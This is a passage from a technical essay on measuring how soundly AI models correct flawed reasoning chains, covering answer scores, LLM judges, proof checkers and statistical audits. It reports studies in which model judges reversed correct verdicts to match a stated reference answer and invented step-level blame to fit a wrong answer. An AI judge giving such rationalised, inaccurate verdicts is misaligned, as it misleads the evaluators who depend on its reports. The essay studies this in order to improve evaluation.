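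Whether a changed problem exposes a faulty correction depends on what is changed. Suppose a corrector wrongly puts a minus sign in front of both averages in the midpoint problem. The signs cancel in the product whatever the endpoints are, so only changing the question, for example to ask for the midpoint itself, would expose the mistake. In the reflection problem, undoing two rounds instead of six would still give the right answer if the coordinates changed, but not if the number of rounds changed to seven.

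Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, developed a version of this test for research-level mathematics. They give a model a problem and a proposed solution, then ask it related questions with known answers. The solution's score is the model's average accuracy on those questions:

U(C) = average over Q\* of P(the model answers Q\* correctly after reading C),

where C is the proposed solution and Q\* is a related question. Experts wrote the 70 main problems and up to two related questions for each, and people checked the reasoning in nine model-written solutions per problem.

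When GPT-OSS-120B scored solutions through related questions, a randomly chosen correct solution outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% when the model judged the solutions directly. The advantage disappeared on easier contest problems, where the smaller GPT-OSS-20B separated the solutions better as a judge (69.1%) than through related questions (64.0%). Son and colleagues explain that a model may answer an easy related question correctly whatever solution it has read, sometimes by repairing the errors in a wrong one. Related questions therefore need their own baseline, in which the model sees the question without a solution. They are also expensive to write well. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each main problem with its related questions and solutions.

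### False credit that survives the controls

Some unsound chains would pass all of these tests. A problem might depend on a substitution that the finishing model can't find by itself. The corrector supplies it but then makes an algebra mistake, which the finishing model repairs before reaching the right answer. The corrector deserves credit for the substitution, but its chain is unsound. The finishing model fails with the problem alone, with the flawed chain and with a reworded version, so none of these baselines explains its success. Removing the stated answer makes no difference. Hiding the problem doesn't stop the finishing model from repairing the mistake if it is visible in the chain, and the substitution still works when the numbers change.

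A false step that never affects the answer can also go undetected. In the logic puzzle whose answer stayed at −69 despite a miscalculated value, changing the inputs slightly or asking a weaker model to finish the chain would still leave the answer correct. The mistake is easy to find only by reading the step that contains it.

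## Checking the corrected steps directly

A person, a judge or a proof checker can read the corrected steps, but any of these readers can make mistakes. The formula for the answer score also works here if s is the share of sound chains that the reader passes and f is the share of unsound chains that it passes. If 40% of the chains are sound, a reader that passes 95% of sound chains and 20% of unsound ones will report a soundness rate of 50%.

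### How often people agree

The physics study *The Answer Is Not the Argument* measured agreement between pairs of annotators in a pilot, and between physicists and models in the main study. In the pilot, six annotators independently read 18 solutions after training on worked examples and a video. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them through a structured debate. The table gives the agreement for both.

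| Question | Pilot annotators | Physicists and models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Is there an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step has the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

The 51.4% figure covers only solutions where both sides named a step, and random placement would have given 15.1%. Two neighbouring steps were often both defensible choices, and counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the pilot figure from 43.4% to 64.3%. The pilot annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but they gave the same rating 92% of the time, so the researchers dropped the question.

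An evaluator who needs only the soundness rate should ask people whether a chain contains an error, not where the first one is. If the evaluator planted the error, the evaluator knows where it is, and people can check whether it is gone.

Clear rules about what counts as an error seem to help graders agree. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for competition problems. The 13 graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect under written rules about acceptable omissions, and could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted. About 10% of the proofs had two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

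The researchers used this figure to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p,

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5%. But graders' mistakes probably aren't independent. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and an error that is easy for one person to miss is easy for another to miss too. When both miss it, they agree, so the true error rate could be higher than 5%.

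The graders also read solutions that had reached the right answer to problems with known answers. When a valid proof was required as well, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. The false discovery rate was therefore at least 8% for Gemini and close to 30% or more for o3, although the two models had similar final-answer accuracy. Two correctors that differed in this way would get about the same answer score.

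### Judges that read the steps

Neither of the automatic checks that Singh and colleagues ran on MWP-MISTAKE can establish that a chain of reasoning is valid. ReasonEval can detect faults that don't show in the final answer, but its average rating can obscure a single bad step among many good ones. Text similarity can reveal a complete rewrite, but it is almost no guide to validity, because a wrong step can differ from the right one by a single character, as "h = 3" and "h = −3" do in the midpoint problem.

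A judge can instead label the steps, as people do. In the physics study, eight judges read each problem and its numbered solution and reported the first false step, if there was one. The next table shows how well five of them did without seeing the reference answer. A solution counts as sound only if it contains no false step.

| Judge | Sound solutions passed, s | Unsound solutions passed, f | s − f |
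|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.1% | 27.4% | 68.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.2% | 23.1% | 59.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 83.7% | 57.4% | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 35.2% | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.8% | 2.8% | 5.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97% of the unsound solutions, but only because it rejected nearly every solution. Fable 5 was by far the best, but its pass rate would still overstate a low soundness rate. If 40% of the corrected chains were sound, it would pass 55% of all the corrected chains (0.40 × 0.961 + 0.60 × 0.274).

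The researchers also tried showing the judges one step at a time, hiding the later steps. The average share of first errors that the judges located exactly fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. This method also gives a judge a chance to raise a false alarm at every step, so a long chain of sound reasoning is more likely to fail than a short one.

Judges did better on the competition proofs. On a test set of 292, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the graders' 90.4% agreement with each other. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GPT-5's agreement to 90.8%. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict only 61.4% of the time, less often than a judge that rejected every proof would have, since 64% of the proofs were incorrect.

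Three of the four models that judged one another's proofs were least accurate when judging their own. For example, o3 was right about 76.9% of its own proofs and 84.8% to 87.8% of the other models' proofs. Some proofs may be harder to judge than others, but it seems sensible not to have a model judge its own corrections.

Results are less favourable for university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts and seven model judges grade the same proofs, which five models had written for 272 problems. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the proofs the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

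DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', at 72.2%, but this was partly because its mistakes cancelled out. For every 100 proofs, it wrongly rejected about 8 and wrongly passed about 13. The cancellation depends on how many proofs are sound. With the same error rates and a soundness rate of only 30%, DeepSeek-V3 would pass

0.30 × 0.877 + 0.70 × 0.396 ≈ 54%.

An evaluator who chose this judge because its pass rate matched the experts' on good material could be badly misled about a weak corrector.

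Errors also varied by subject. Judges tended to be too generous in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, some were too harsh, apparently because they penalised routine steps that experts let pass. Two of the judges gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, which doesn't affect soundness. A corrector's score could therefore depend partly on the mix of subjects and on how the corrector formats its work.

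Stricter instructions made little difference. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, and its correlation with the experts' scores went from 0.69 to 0.67. The comparison is limited because the experts had used only the first scheme, so even a judge that applied the second perfectly might have agreed with them less. But asking for a pass or fail instead of a graded score didn't eliminate the leniency either.

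Training can improve judges. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on their graders' verdicts and raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%. But a judge rewarded only for the right verdict can correctly reject a proof for an imaginary reason. DeepSeek addressed this in DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model it released in November 2025. It trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score the proof, then trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. Adding the second model's assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the second model also provided those quality ratings, so any errors in the criticisms that it tended to miss wouldn't have lowered them.

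### Checklists and questions about the original error

A judge may find it easier to answer several narrow questions than one broad one. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides checklists for 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities, with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no items each. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers revised it. GPT-4.1 checks a response against each item. Experts considered 96.1% of 854 sampled items appropriate.

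In a separate test, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 90% of about 100 judgements. With so few judgements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. Small error rates also add up when a response has to satisfy every item on a checklist. If a judge is right 90% of the time on each of ten items and its errors are independent, it judges all ten correctly only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

Checklists are good at finding missing steps but can miss false ones. A checklist for the midpoint problem might require the solution to find h = −3, find k = 3 and multiply them to get −9. A corrected chain that met all three requirements but added a false remark would pass. One that validly computed (−6 × 6)/4 = −9 would fail the first item, because h never appears. An evaluator could add an item for whether every statement is true, but that is the broad question the checklist was meant to avoid.

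A checklist can also reveal the evaluator's criteria to the model being tested. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve its answers without help, the share that satisfied every checklist item rose only from 29.5% to 31.3% after four revisions. When they showed it the checklist, the share reached 75.8%. They conclude that the model can make the changes but struggles to work out which ones are needed. That is plausible, but the model had also seen the criteria that the judge would apply, so its responses may have improved less by any other standard. In a correction test, the model making the corrections should not see the checklist.

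An evaluator mainly interested in repair can ask whether the corrector fixed the original error. *MagiC*, the image-reasoning benchmark mentioned earlier, does this using human-written corrections. In one of its chains, a model misidentifies an appliance on a kitchen counter as a microwave and gives that as its answer. An annotator rewrote the faulty step to say that the appliance is a white toaster. When a model continues from the faulty step, the judge's instructions are to say yes only if the continuation identifies and resolves the mistake, and not if it ignores or sidesteps it.

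The models passed this test in 26% to 47% of cases, and within one family larger models did better. A model that fixes the error without mentioning it should fail, even if it reaches the right answer. That is reasonable for testing whether a model notices errors, but too strict if the evaluator only cares about the corrected chain. GPT-4o's correction of the midpoint problem would still be sound if it had never mentioned the original mistake. The test is also too lenient as a measure of soundness, because the judge looks for one correction and doesn't check the rest of the continuation.

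It is unclear how reliable this judge is. The people who labelled the steps agreed with each other fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *MagiC* reports that its judge matched human labels 91.5% of the time, but those labels were for final answers. Deciding whether a model has acknowledged and fixed a particular mistake is probably harder than judging a final answer.

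### Judges that know the reference answer

Evaluators usually have the reference answer and can show it to the judge. The physics study tested this with the same 237 solutions and eight judges. Some prompts presented the answer as an unverified suggestion, while others described it as known to be correct and included a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

The researchers measured the judges' *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsound solutions they flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judges averaged 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the answer marked as correct.

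| Solutions that the judges flagged | Without the answer | With the answer marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, but a false step | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer and no false step | 35% | 24% |

The improvement in finding errors came entirely from solutions with wrong answers, where a judge can tell that something is wrong just by comparing two answers. On the 24 solutions that contained errors but reached the right answer, the change was −8.3 percentage points (95% interval: −19.6 to +3.0). This is no evidence that the answer helped, but the sample is too small to show that it did harm.

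A short program that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the reference would have outscored the judges without reading any of the reasoning. It would catch the 83 of 107 unsound solutions that had wrong answers (77.6%) and pass every sound solution. Its balanced accuracy, the headline measure, would be (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888, compared with the judges' 0.796. But it would miss the 24 unsound solutions with right answers, which are the ones an evaluator needs a judge to find.

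Seeing the answer also led judges to change their verdicts. In another condition, the researchers showed each judge its own earlier verdict and then revealed the answer. The judges flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer solutions whose errors they had missed. They also withdrew some correct criticisms of right-answer solutions, more often than when the researchers simply asked them to think again.

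Knowing the answer helped judges notice that an error existed more than it helped them locate the first one exactly. The share of first errors they located exactly rose from 26.1% to 37.9%. The share they placed too late also rose, from 20.9% to 34.7%, perhaps because they saw a wrong conclusion and worked backwards until they found a step to blame.

These comparisons involve different solutions, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which only the stated reference answer changed. They took 82 unsound solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of the solutions than when they were shown the true answer, and 38.9 points fewer than when they were shown no answer. Fable 5 flagged 19% of them, down from 83% when it was shown no answer.

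Judges even passed solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge had located the first error exactly without seeing any answer. When given a false answer that matched the solution's conclusion, the judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases (55%). When given the true answer, it passed the solution in only two.

The reverse also happened when the researchers gave the judges 50 solutions with no known errors, each with a wrong answer that another model had produced for the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of just reporting that the conclusion didn't match, so its explanation would look like a genuine check of the reasoning.

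It is better to keep the reference answer from the judge and combine the judge's verdict with the answer score afterwards. A solution that reaches a reliable answer is more likely to be sound, but a program can already compare the answers. If the judge relies on the same comparison, its verdict adds little to the answer score, and it will tend to pass unsound corrections that reach the right answer. A wrong reference answer also becomes more damaging, because a corrected chain that reproduces the mistake may then pass both checks.

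Showing judges a full reference solution had a much smaller effect on the competition proofs. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and no judge gained more than 4.7 points. Many olympiad problems ask for a proof instead of a number, so judges often can't compare final answers. The result suggests that a correct proof to compare against doesn't make it much easier to find the flaw in a different proof.

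### Translating the chain into a formal proof

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. A corrected chain must first be translated into a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, usually by a language model. A translation of the midpoint solution would define h as (1 + (−7))/2 and k as (1 + 5)/2, then state three claims to prove: h = −3, k = 3 and h × k = −9. Lean would accept suitable proofs of these claims, but no proof of h = 6.

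If the proof has no unfinished parts and adds no assumptions, a pass shows that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. This is far stronger evidence than a judge's opinion, but it applies only to the translation, which may not have the same meaning as the chain.

The translator can reintroduce the problem that finishing models have. A language model that reads h = 6 might correct it to h = −3, and Lean would then check the translator's correction. It could also write the chain's claims as assumptions instead of statements to prove. The assumptions h = (1 + (−7))/2 and h = 6 contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, including the correct answer −9. A poor choice of number type can also change the meaning. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 1 − 7 equals 0.

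Bad reasoning can get credit even when the translation is faithful, if the prover (the program or model that finds the formal proof) fills in the gaps. In the problem about pairs of functions, the model checked its guess only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution. That conclusion is true, so if the formal version contains just the problem and the conclusion, a strong prover may find a valid proof that the model never gave. Translating each step separately makes this less likely, as does requiring each step to follow from the ones the chain cites. But the prover could still justify a true step in a way unrelated to the chain's reason for it.

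*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) measured how often accepted translations change the meaning. A language model translated each text, then revised its translation up to five times using feedback from the proof checker and four judges. The table shows the results for ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, and e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences with explanations.

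| Final translations | ProofNet | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker accepts | 91.4% | 99.7% |
| Proof checker accepts and a separate judge finds faithful | 75.6% | 63.3% |

By this measure, about 17% of the accepted ProofNet translations and 37% of the accepted e-SNLI translations weren't faithful. The real ProofNet figure may be higher, because the judge missed 72% of the unfaithful translations that people identified there. On e-SNLI, it missed many unfaithful translations and also marked many faithful ones as unfaithful.

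In one e-SNLI case, a revision meant to fix a gap in the reasoning added the premise that x is human. The source didn't state this, but it was plausible, and the judge that compared the statements with the source didn't flag it. Such a premise can make an incomplete argument pass a proof checker. If this happened to a corrected chain, the corrector would get credit for a premise that the translator added.

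Pressure to satisfy the proof checker makes such changes more likely. The system kept any revision that brought the translation closer to acceptance, even if a judge had warned that the meaning had changed. The researchers traced five cases in the Lean datasets in which a revision made a faithful translation unfaithful. The system kept three of these revisions because they satisfied the proof checker better, though judges had flagged new problems in two of the three.

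Comparing each formal statement with its source sentence catches some wrong translations that pass the other checks. When the researchers removed the judge that makes this comparison, the system returned a wrong translation that passed all remaining checks on 15.2% of ProofNet problems, up about 6 percentage points, and on 28.0% of e-SNLI problems, up about 17 points.

But adding an imperfect check to a system that keeps revising until everything passes can also do harm. Let c be the share of problems for which the system returns a correct translation that passes its checks, and w the share for which it returns a wrong one that passes. Suppose a new check rejects a share r of those correct translations and misses a share m of the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the sequence of candidate translations stays the same, the new share of wrong translations that pass, w′, satisfies

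m·w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c·r.

With c = 60%, w = 10%, r = 5% and m = 40%, w′ would be between 4% and 13%. It can exceed w because a rejected correct translation goes back for revision, and a later, wrong version may pass. If the evaluator checks each translation only once, this can't happen, because an extra check can only reduce the number of wrong translations that pass.

A failed formal check doesn't prove that a chain is unsound. The translation may be wrong, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. The judges can also be too strict. On ProntoQA, a set of simple logic problems, people found every first translation they examined to be correct, yet 24% of them had failed at least one check. The samples were small, probably about 25 problems per dataset.

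Weak provers used to be a serious limitation. In 2025, the best openly available prover that Dekoninck and colleagues considered found formal proofs for fewer than 19% of the problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid natural-language proofs for almost 83% of the subset they tested. Provers have improved greatly since, so they should now reject fewer sound chains for lack of a proof. But they can also fill larger gaps in unsound chains, which makes it more important to translate each step and not just the conclusion.

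## Using a small checked sample to adjust the answer score

An evaluator can compute the answer score for every corrected chain and have people check the steps of only a few. One way to combine the results is to solve the score formula for the soundness rate. Since S = f + v·(s − f),

v = (S − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the answer score is 0.81, and checks on a sample give s = 0.95 and f = 0.60. Then v = 0.21/0.35 = 0.60.

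Dividing by 0.35 multiplies any error in S by about 2.9. With 1,000 chains, chance can easily move S by 2.4 points either way, which moves the estimate of v by about 7 points even if s and f are exactly right. Errors in s and f also change the estimate. If f were really 0.65, v would be 0.53.

The formula can also give impossible results. With the same s and f, an answer score of 0.55 gives v = −0.14. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that no true rate is compatible with such a combination of score, s and f. The estimates of s and f may be wrong, or they may come from a population unlike the one under study.

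Their worked example shows how much an estimate can depend on a few checks. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The formula lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The estimate would have been 5.7% with no false positives among the 32, and below zero with two.

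### Checking right and wrong answers separately

A stratified audit avoids the division. The evaluator separates the chains that led to the reference answer from those that didn't, and checks a random sample from each group. If a is the share of sound chains among the right answers and b is the share among the wrong answers,

v = S·a + (1 − S)·b.

If 70% of the right-answer chains and 20% of the wrong-answer chains are sound, v = 0.81 × 0.70 + 0.19 × 0.20 = 0.605. An error in S now causes an error half as large in v, because a − b is 0.5.

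With 100 checks in each group, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.81² × 0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.19² × 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.074,

so the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.68. This treats S as known, which is reasonable if the question is only about these chains. The same checks also give a false discovery rate of 30%, a sensitivity of about 0.94 and a false-positive rate of about 0.62.

Checking only the chains with right answers would leave v much less certain. It could range from 0.567, if every chain with a wrong answer is unsound, to 0.757, if every one is sound.

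Because 81% of the chains are in the right-answer group, it is better to split the 200 checks in proportion to group size than equally. Checking 162 chains with right answers and 38 with wrong ones reduces the margin from 7.4 points to 6.2. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a larger difference when they grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.56 points with equal numbers per group and 2.46 points with proportional numbers. Stated confidence was often far from the true accuracy, but this didn't bias the estimate, because the groups only determined which answers to check.

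### How much the answer score adds

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few careful labels. In its basic form, the evaluator checks a random sample of chains and corrects the answer score by the average error:

v = S + (sound chains with wrong answers − unsound chains with right answers) / chains checked.

If 200 checks find 8 sound chains with wrong answers and 49 unsound chains with right answers, v = 0.81 + (8 − 49)/200 = 0.605.

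A refined version, PPI++, starts from the share of sound chains in the sample and adjusts it if the sample contains unusually many or few right answers:

v = v_sample + λ·(S − S_sample).

Suppose 85% of the sampled chains have right answers, compared with 81% of all chains. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls by 2 points. With λ = 0, the answer score is not used, and λ = 1 gives the basic method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with the best λ and large samples, no standard method is more precise for yes-or-no outcomes. When the evaluator has answer scores for far more chains than people can check, the best λ is close to a − b, which is 0.5 here.

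The table compares ways of using 200 checks, with the rates from the audit above and S treated as known.

| Use of the 200 checks | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no answer score | 6.8 |
| Random sample, basic prediction-powered inference | 6.8 |
| Random sample, PPI++ with λ = 0.5 | 6.2 |
| 162 right answers and 38 wrong ones | 6.2 |
| 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones | 7.4 |
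| Random sample, inverted formula | 15.5 |

The inverted formula does badly because it uses the checks only to estimate s and f. The share of sampled chains that are sound, about 121 of 200, is already a good estimate of v, but the formula doesn't use it.

The answer score adds little. With 200 checks, the best methods are about as precise as 238 random checks with no answer score, so scoring every chain saves about 38 checks. Better information that is easy to collect would save more. In the earlier example with a strong and a weak finishing model, 200 proportional checks are worth about 228 random ones when chains are grouped by the strong model's answers, and about 389 when they are grouped by both models' answers. That example assumed the two models fail independently, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

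Research on correcting scores from model judges has found similarly modest gains. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the inverted formula and work out when it beats using the same human labels for a direct estimate. For it to do so, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses has to be right more than 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, though one did on an easier benchmark.

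Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 56 pairings of a judge with a model to be scored, and the inverted formula needed fewer human labels in only six. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but correcting the score it gave would have taken four times as many labels as a direct estimate. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted nearly every answer would also have looked accurate. The comparisons also understate the work of using a judge, because they leave out the effort of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure its error rates.

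Chen and colleagues used 10% of the votes in Chatbot Arena data as labels. The inverted formula gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are nearly useless for a rate between 0 and 1. The best methods gave widths of 0.27 to 0.30. Each comparison had 41 to 49 labels, and the usual formula applied to those labels alone gives widths of about 0.24 to 0.26, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing.

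Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend starting with proportional sampling within groups of similar scores. In their main tests, after they divided responses into ten such groups, the best fixed correction of the estimate reduced mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

### Why each corrector needs its own checks

An evaluator comparing several correctors can't reuse one corrector's a and b for the others if their shares of sound chains (v) differ, even when s and f stay the same. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.60, about 70% of right answers come from sound chains if v is 0.60, but only 40% do if v is 0.30. Applying the better corrector's a and b to the worse one would give it a soundness rate of 0.54 instead of 0.30. Lee and colleagues prefer the inverted formula partly because it stays correct when only the share of sound chains changes.

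But s and f usually change as well. Correctors A and B from earlier had soundness rates of 0.50 and 0.40 but answer scores of 0.625 and 0.80, because f was 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. If the evaluator uses the average f, 0.5, for both, the inverted formula gives estimated soundness rates of 0.28 for A and 0.67 for B. The answer scores already wrongly ranked B above A, and the adjustment more than doubles the gap between them.

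Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's s − f was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

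Using the same error rates for two models can distort the comparison even when their values of s − f are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference in s − f between the two models could have been due to chance, and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. With shared error rates, Gemma still appeared 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero.

The rates also depend on the problems, as the different rescue rates for planted and natural errors showed. A value of f from one problem set can therefore be badly wrong for another. The safest course is to sample from every combination of corrector and problem set that the paper reports separately.

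### When the checkers are wrong

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines sensitivity using samples whose disease status is known "with certainty". People who check reasoning can't be that certain, and their mistakes distort the audit's estimate just as a judge's would. If v is 0.60 and checkers make 5% errors in both directions, the audit gives 0.59, which hardly matters. If they pass every sound chain but miss the faults in 15% of unsound ones, the audit gives 0.66, and more checks would narrow the interval around that figure without correcting it.

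The evaluator can apply the inverted formula again to correct for the checkers' errors. In the second case it gives (0.66 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) = 0.60. However, s_c and f_c are hard to learn. It helps to have experts recheck some chains more thoroughly and to mix in chains with known errors, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Like model judges, people may be more lenient when they know that a chain reached the right answer. If they miss one in five of the unsound chains that did, a rises from 70% to 76% and v from 0.605 to about 0.65. So the evaluator should mix chains with right and wrong answers and, as with model judges, withhold the reference answers.

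### Two early audits

Researchers audited generated corrections before these methods came into use for language models, but mainly to decide whether the corrections were good enough for training. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 correct wrong solutions that the open-weight model LLaMA-2-70B gave to GSM8K problems. They read 50 of the corrections and rated 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. Poor corrections missed the wrong step or explained it unreasonably. Good ones fell short of excellent because they followed awkwardly from the earlier steps.

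They then generated corrections on a large scale and kept all those with right answers, including 12,523 for GSM8K. Four poor corrections out of 50 is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%, or roughly 300 to 2,400 of the 12,523. The audit didn't cover the 6,306 corrections they kept for the harder MATH problems or the 7,241 for commonsense questions.

Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a larger audit in *Critic-CoT*. Their critic model labelled each step of a wrong solution, then rewrote it from the first step it considered wrong. They kept the critique and the rewrite if the new answer was right. For each of GSM8K and MATH, they checked 100 critiques and rewrites of wrong solutions, plus 100 critiques of correct solutions.

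| Share that passed the check | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques of wrong solutions | 86% | 85% |
| Rewrites of wrong solutions | 97% | 96% |
| Critiques of correct solutions | 100% | 92% |

If the critiques and rewrites came from the same 100 wrong solutions, as the description suggests, at least 11 in each set had a faulty critique but a flawless rewrite. A right answer was therefore better evidence that the rewritten steps were correct than that the critique was. But a rewrite passed if its new steps were flawless, even if the critique had missed an earlier error that remained in the chain, so 97% may overstate the share of sound chains.

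Both audits checked only corrections that reached the right answer. That makes sense for filtering training data, but it gives at best a false discovery rate. To estimate the soundness rate, the researchers would also have needed S and a sample of corrections with wrong answers.

### What to report

Fiedler offers a checklist for papers that use model judges, and most of it carries over to answer scores. A paper that uses an answer score to measure correction should report:

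- the raw score with its numerator and denominator, the finishing model and its prompt, whether it saw the problem, and how the evaluator removed stated answers;
- the finishing model's score on the same problems with no chain and with the uncorrected chain;
- whether "correct" means repaired or sound, and whether a harmless false step counts as a failure;
- how many right-answer and wrong-answer chains people checked for each corrector, how they chose them, and how many were sound;
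- who the checkers were, what they could see and how often they agreed;
- the adjusted soundness rate, the method behind it, and estimates of s and f for each corrector, all with intervals;
- what the intervals cover, such as the choice of chains to check, the choice of problems or repeated runs of the finishing model.

A paper that compares correctors should report an interval for the difference between them, calculated with their results on each problem paired. It should also report whether early checks influenced which chains people checked later. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, ordinary 95% intervals that pooled both rounds of checks contained the true value only 88.1% to 93.5% of the time.

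A paper can report the basic counts in a sentence or two. For example, it could say that 810 of 1,000 corrected chains led to the reference answer, and that checkers found 113 of 162 right-answer chains and 8 of 38 wrong-answer chains sound. Readers could then work out the soundness rate of 0.605 and its interval of 0.54 to 0.67. If s − f is small or differs a lot between correctors, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result.
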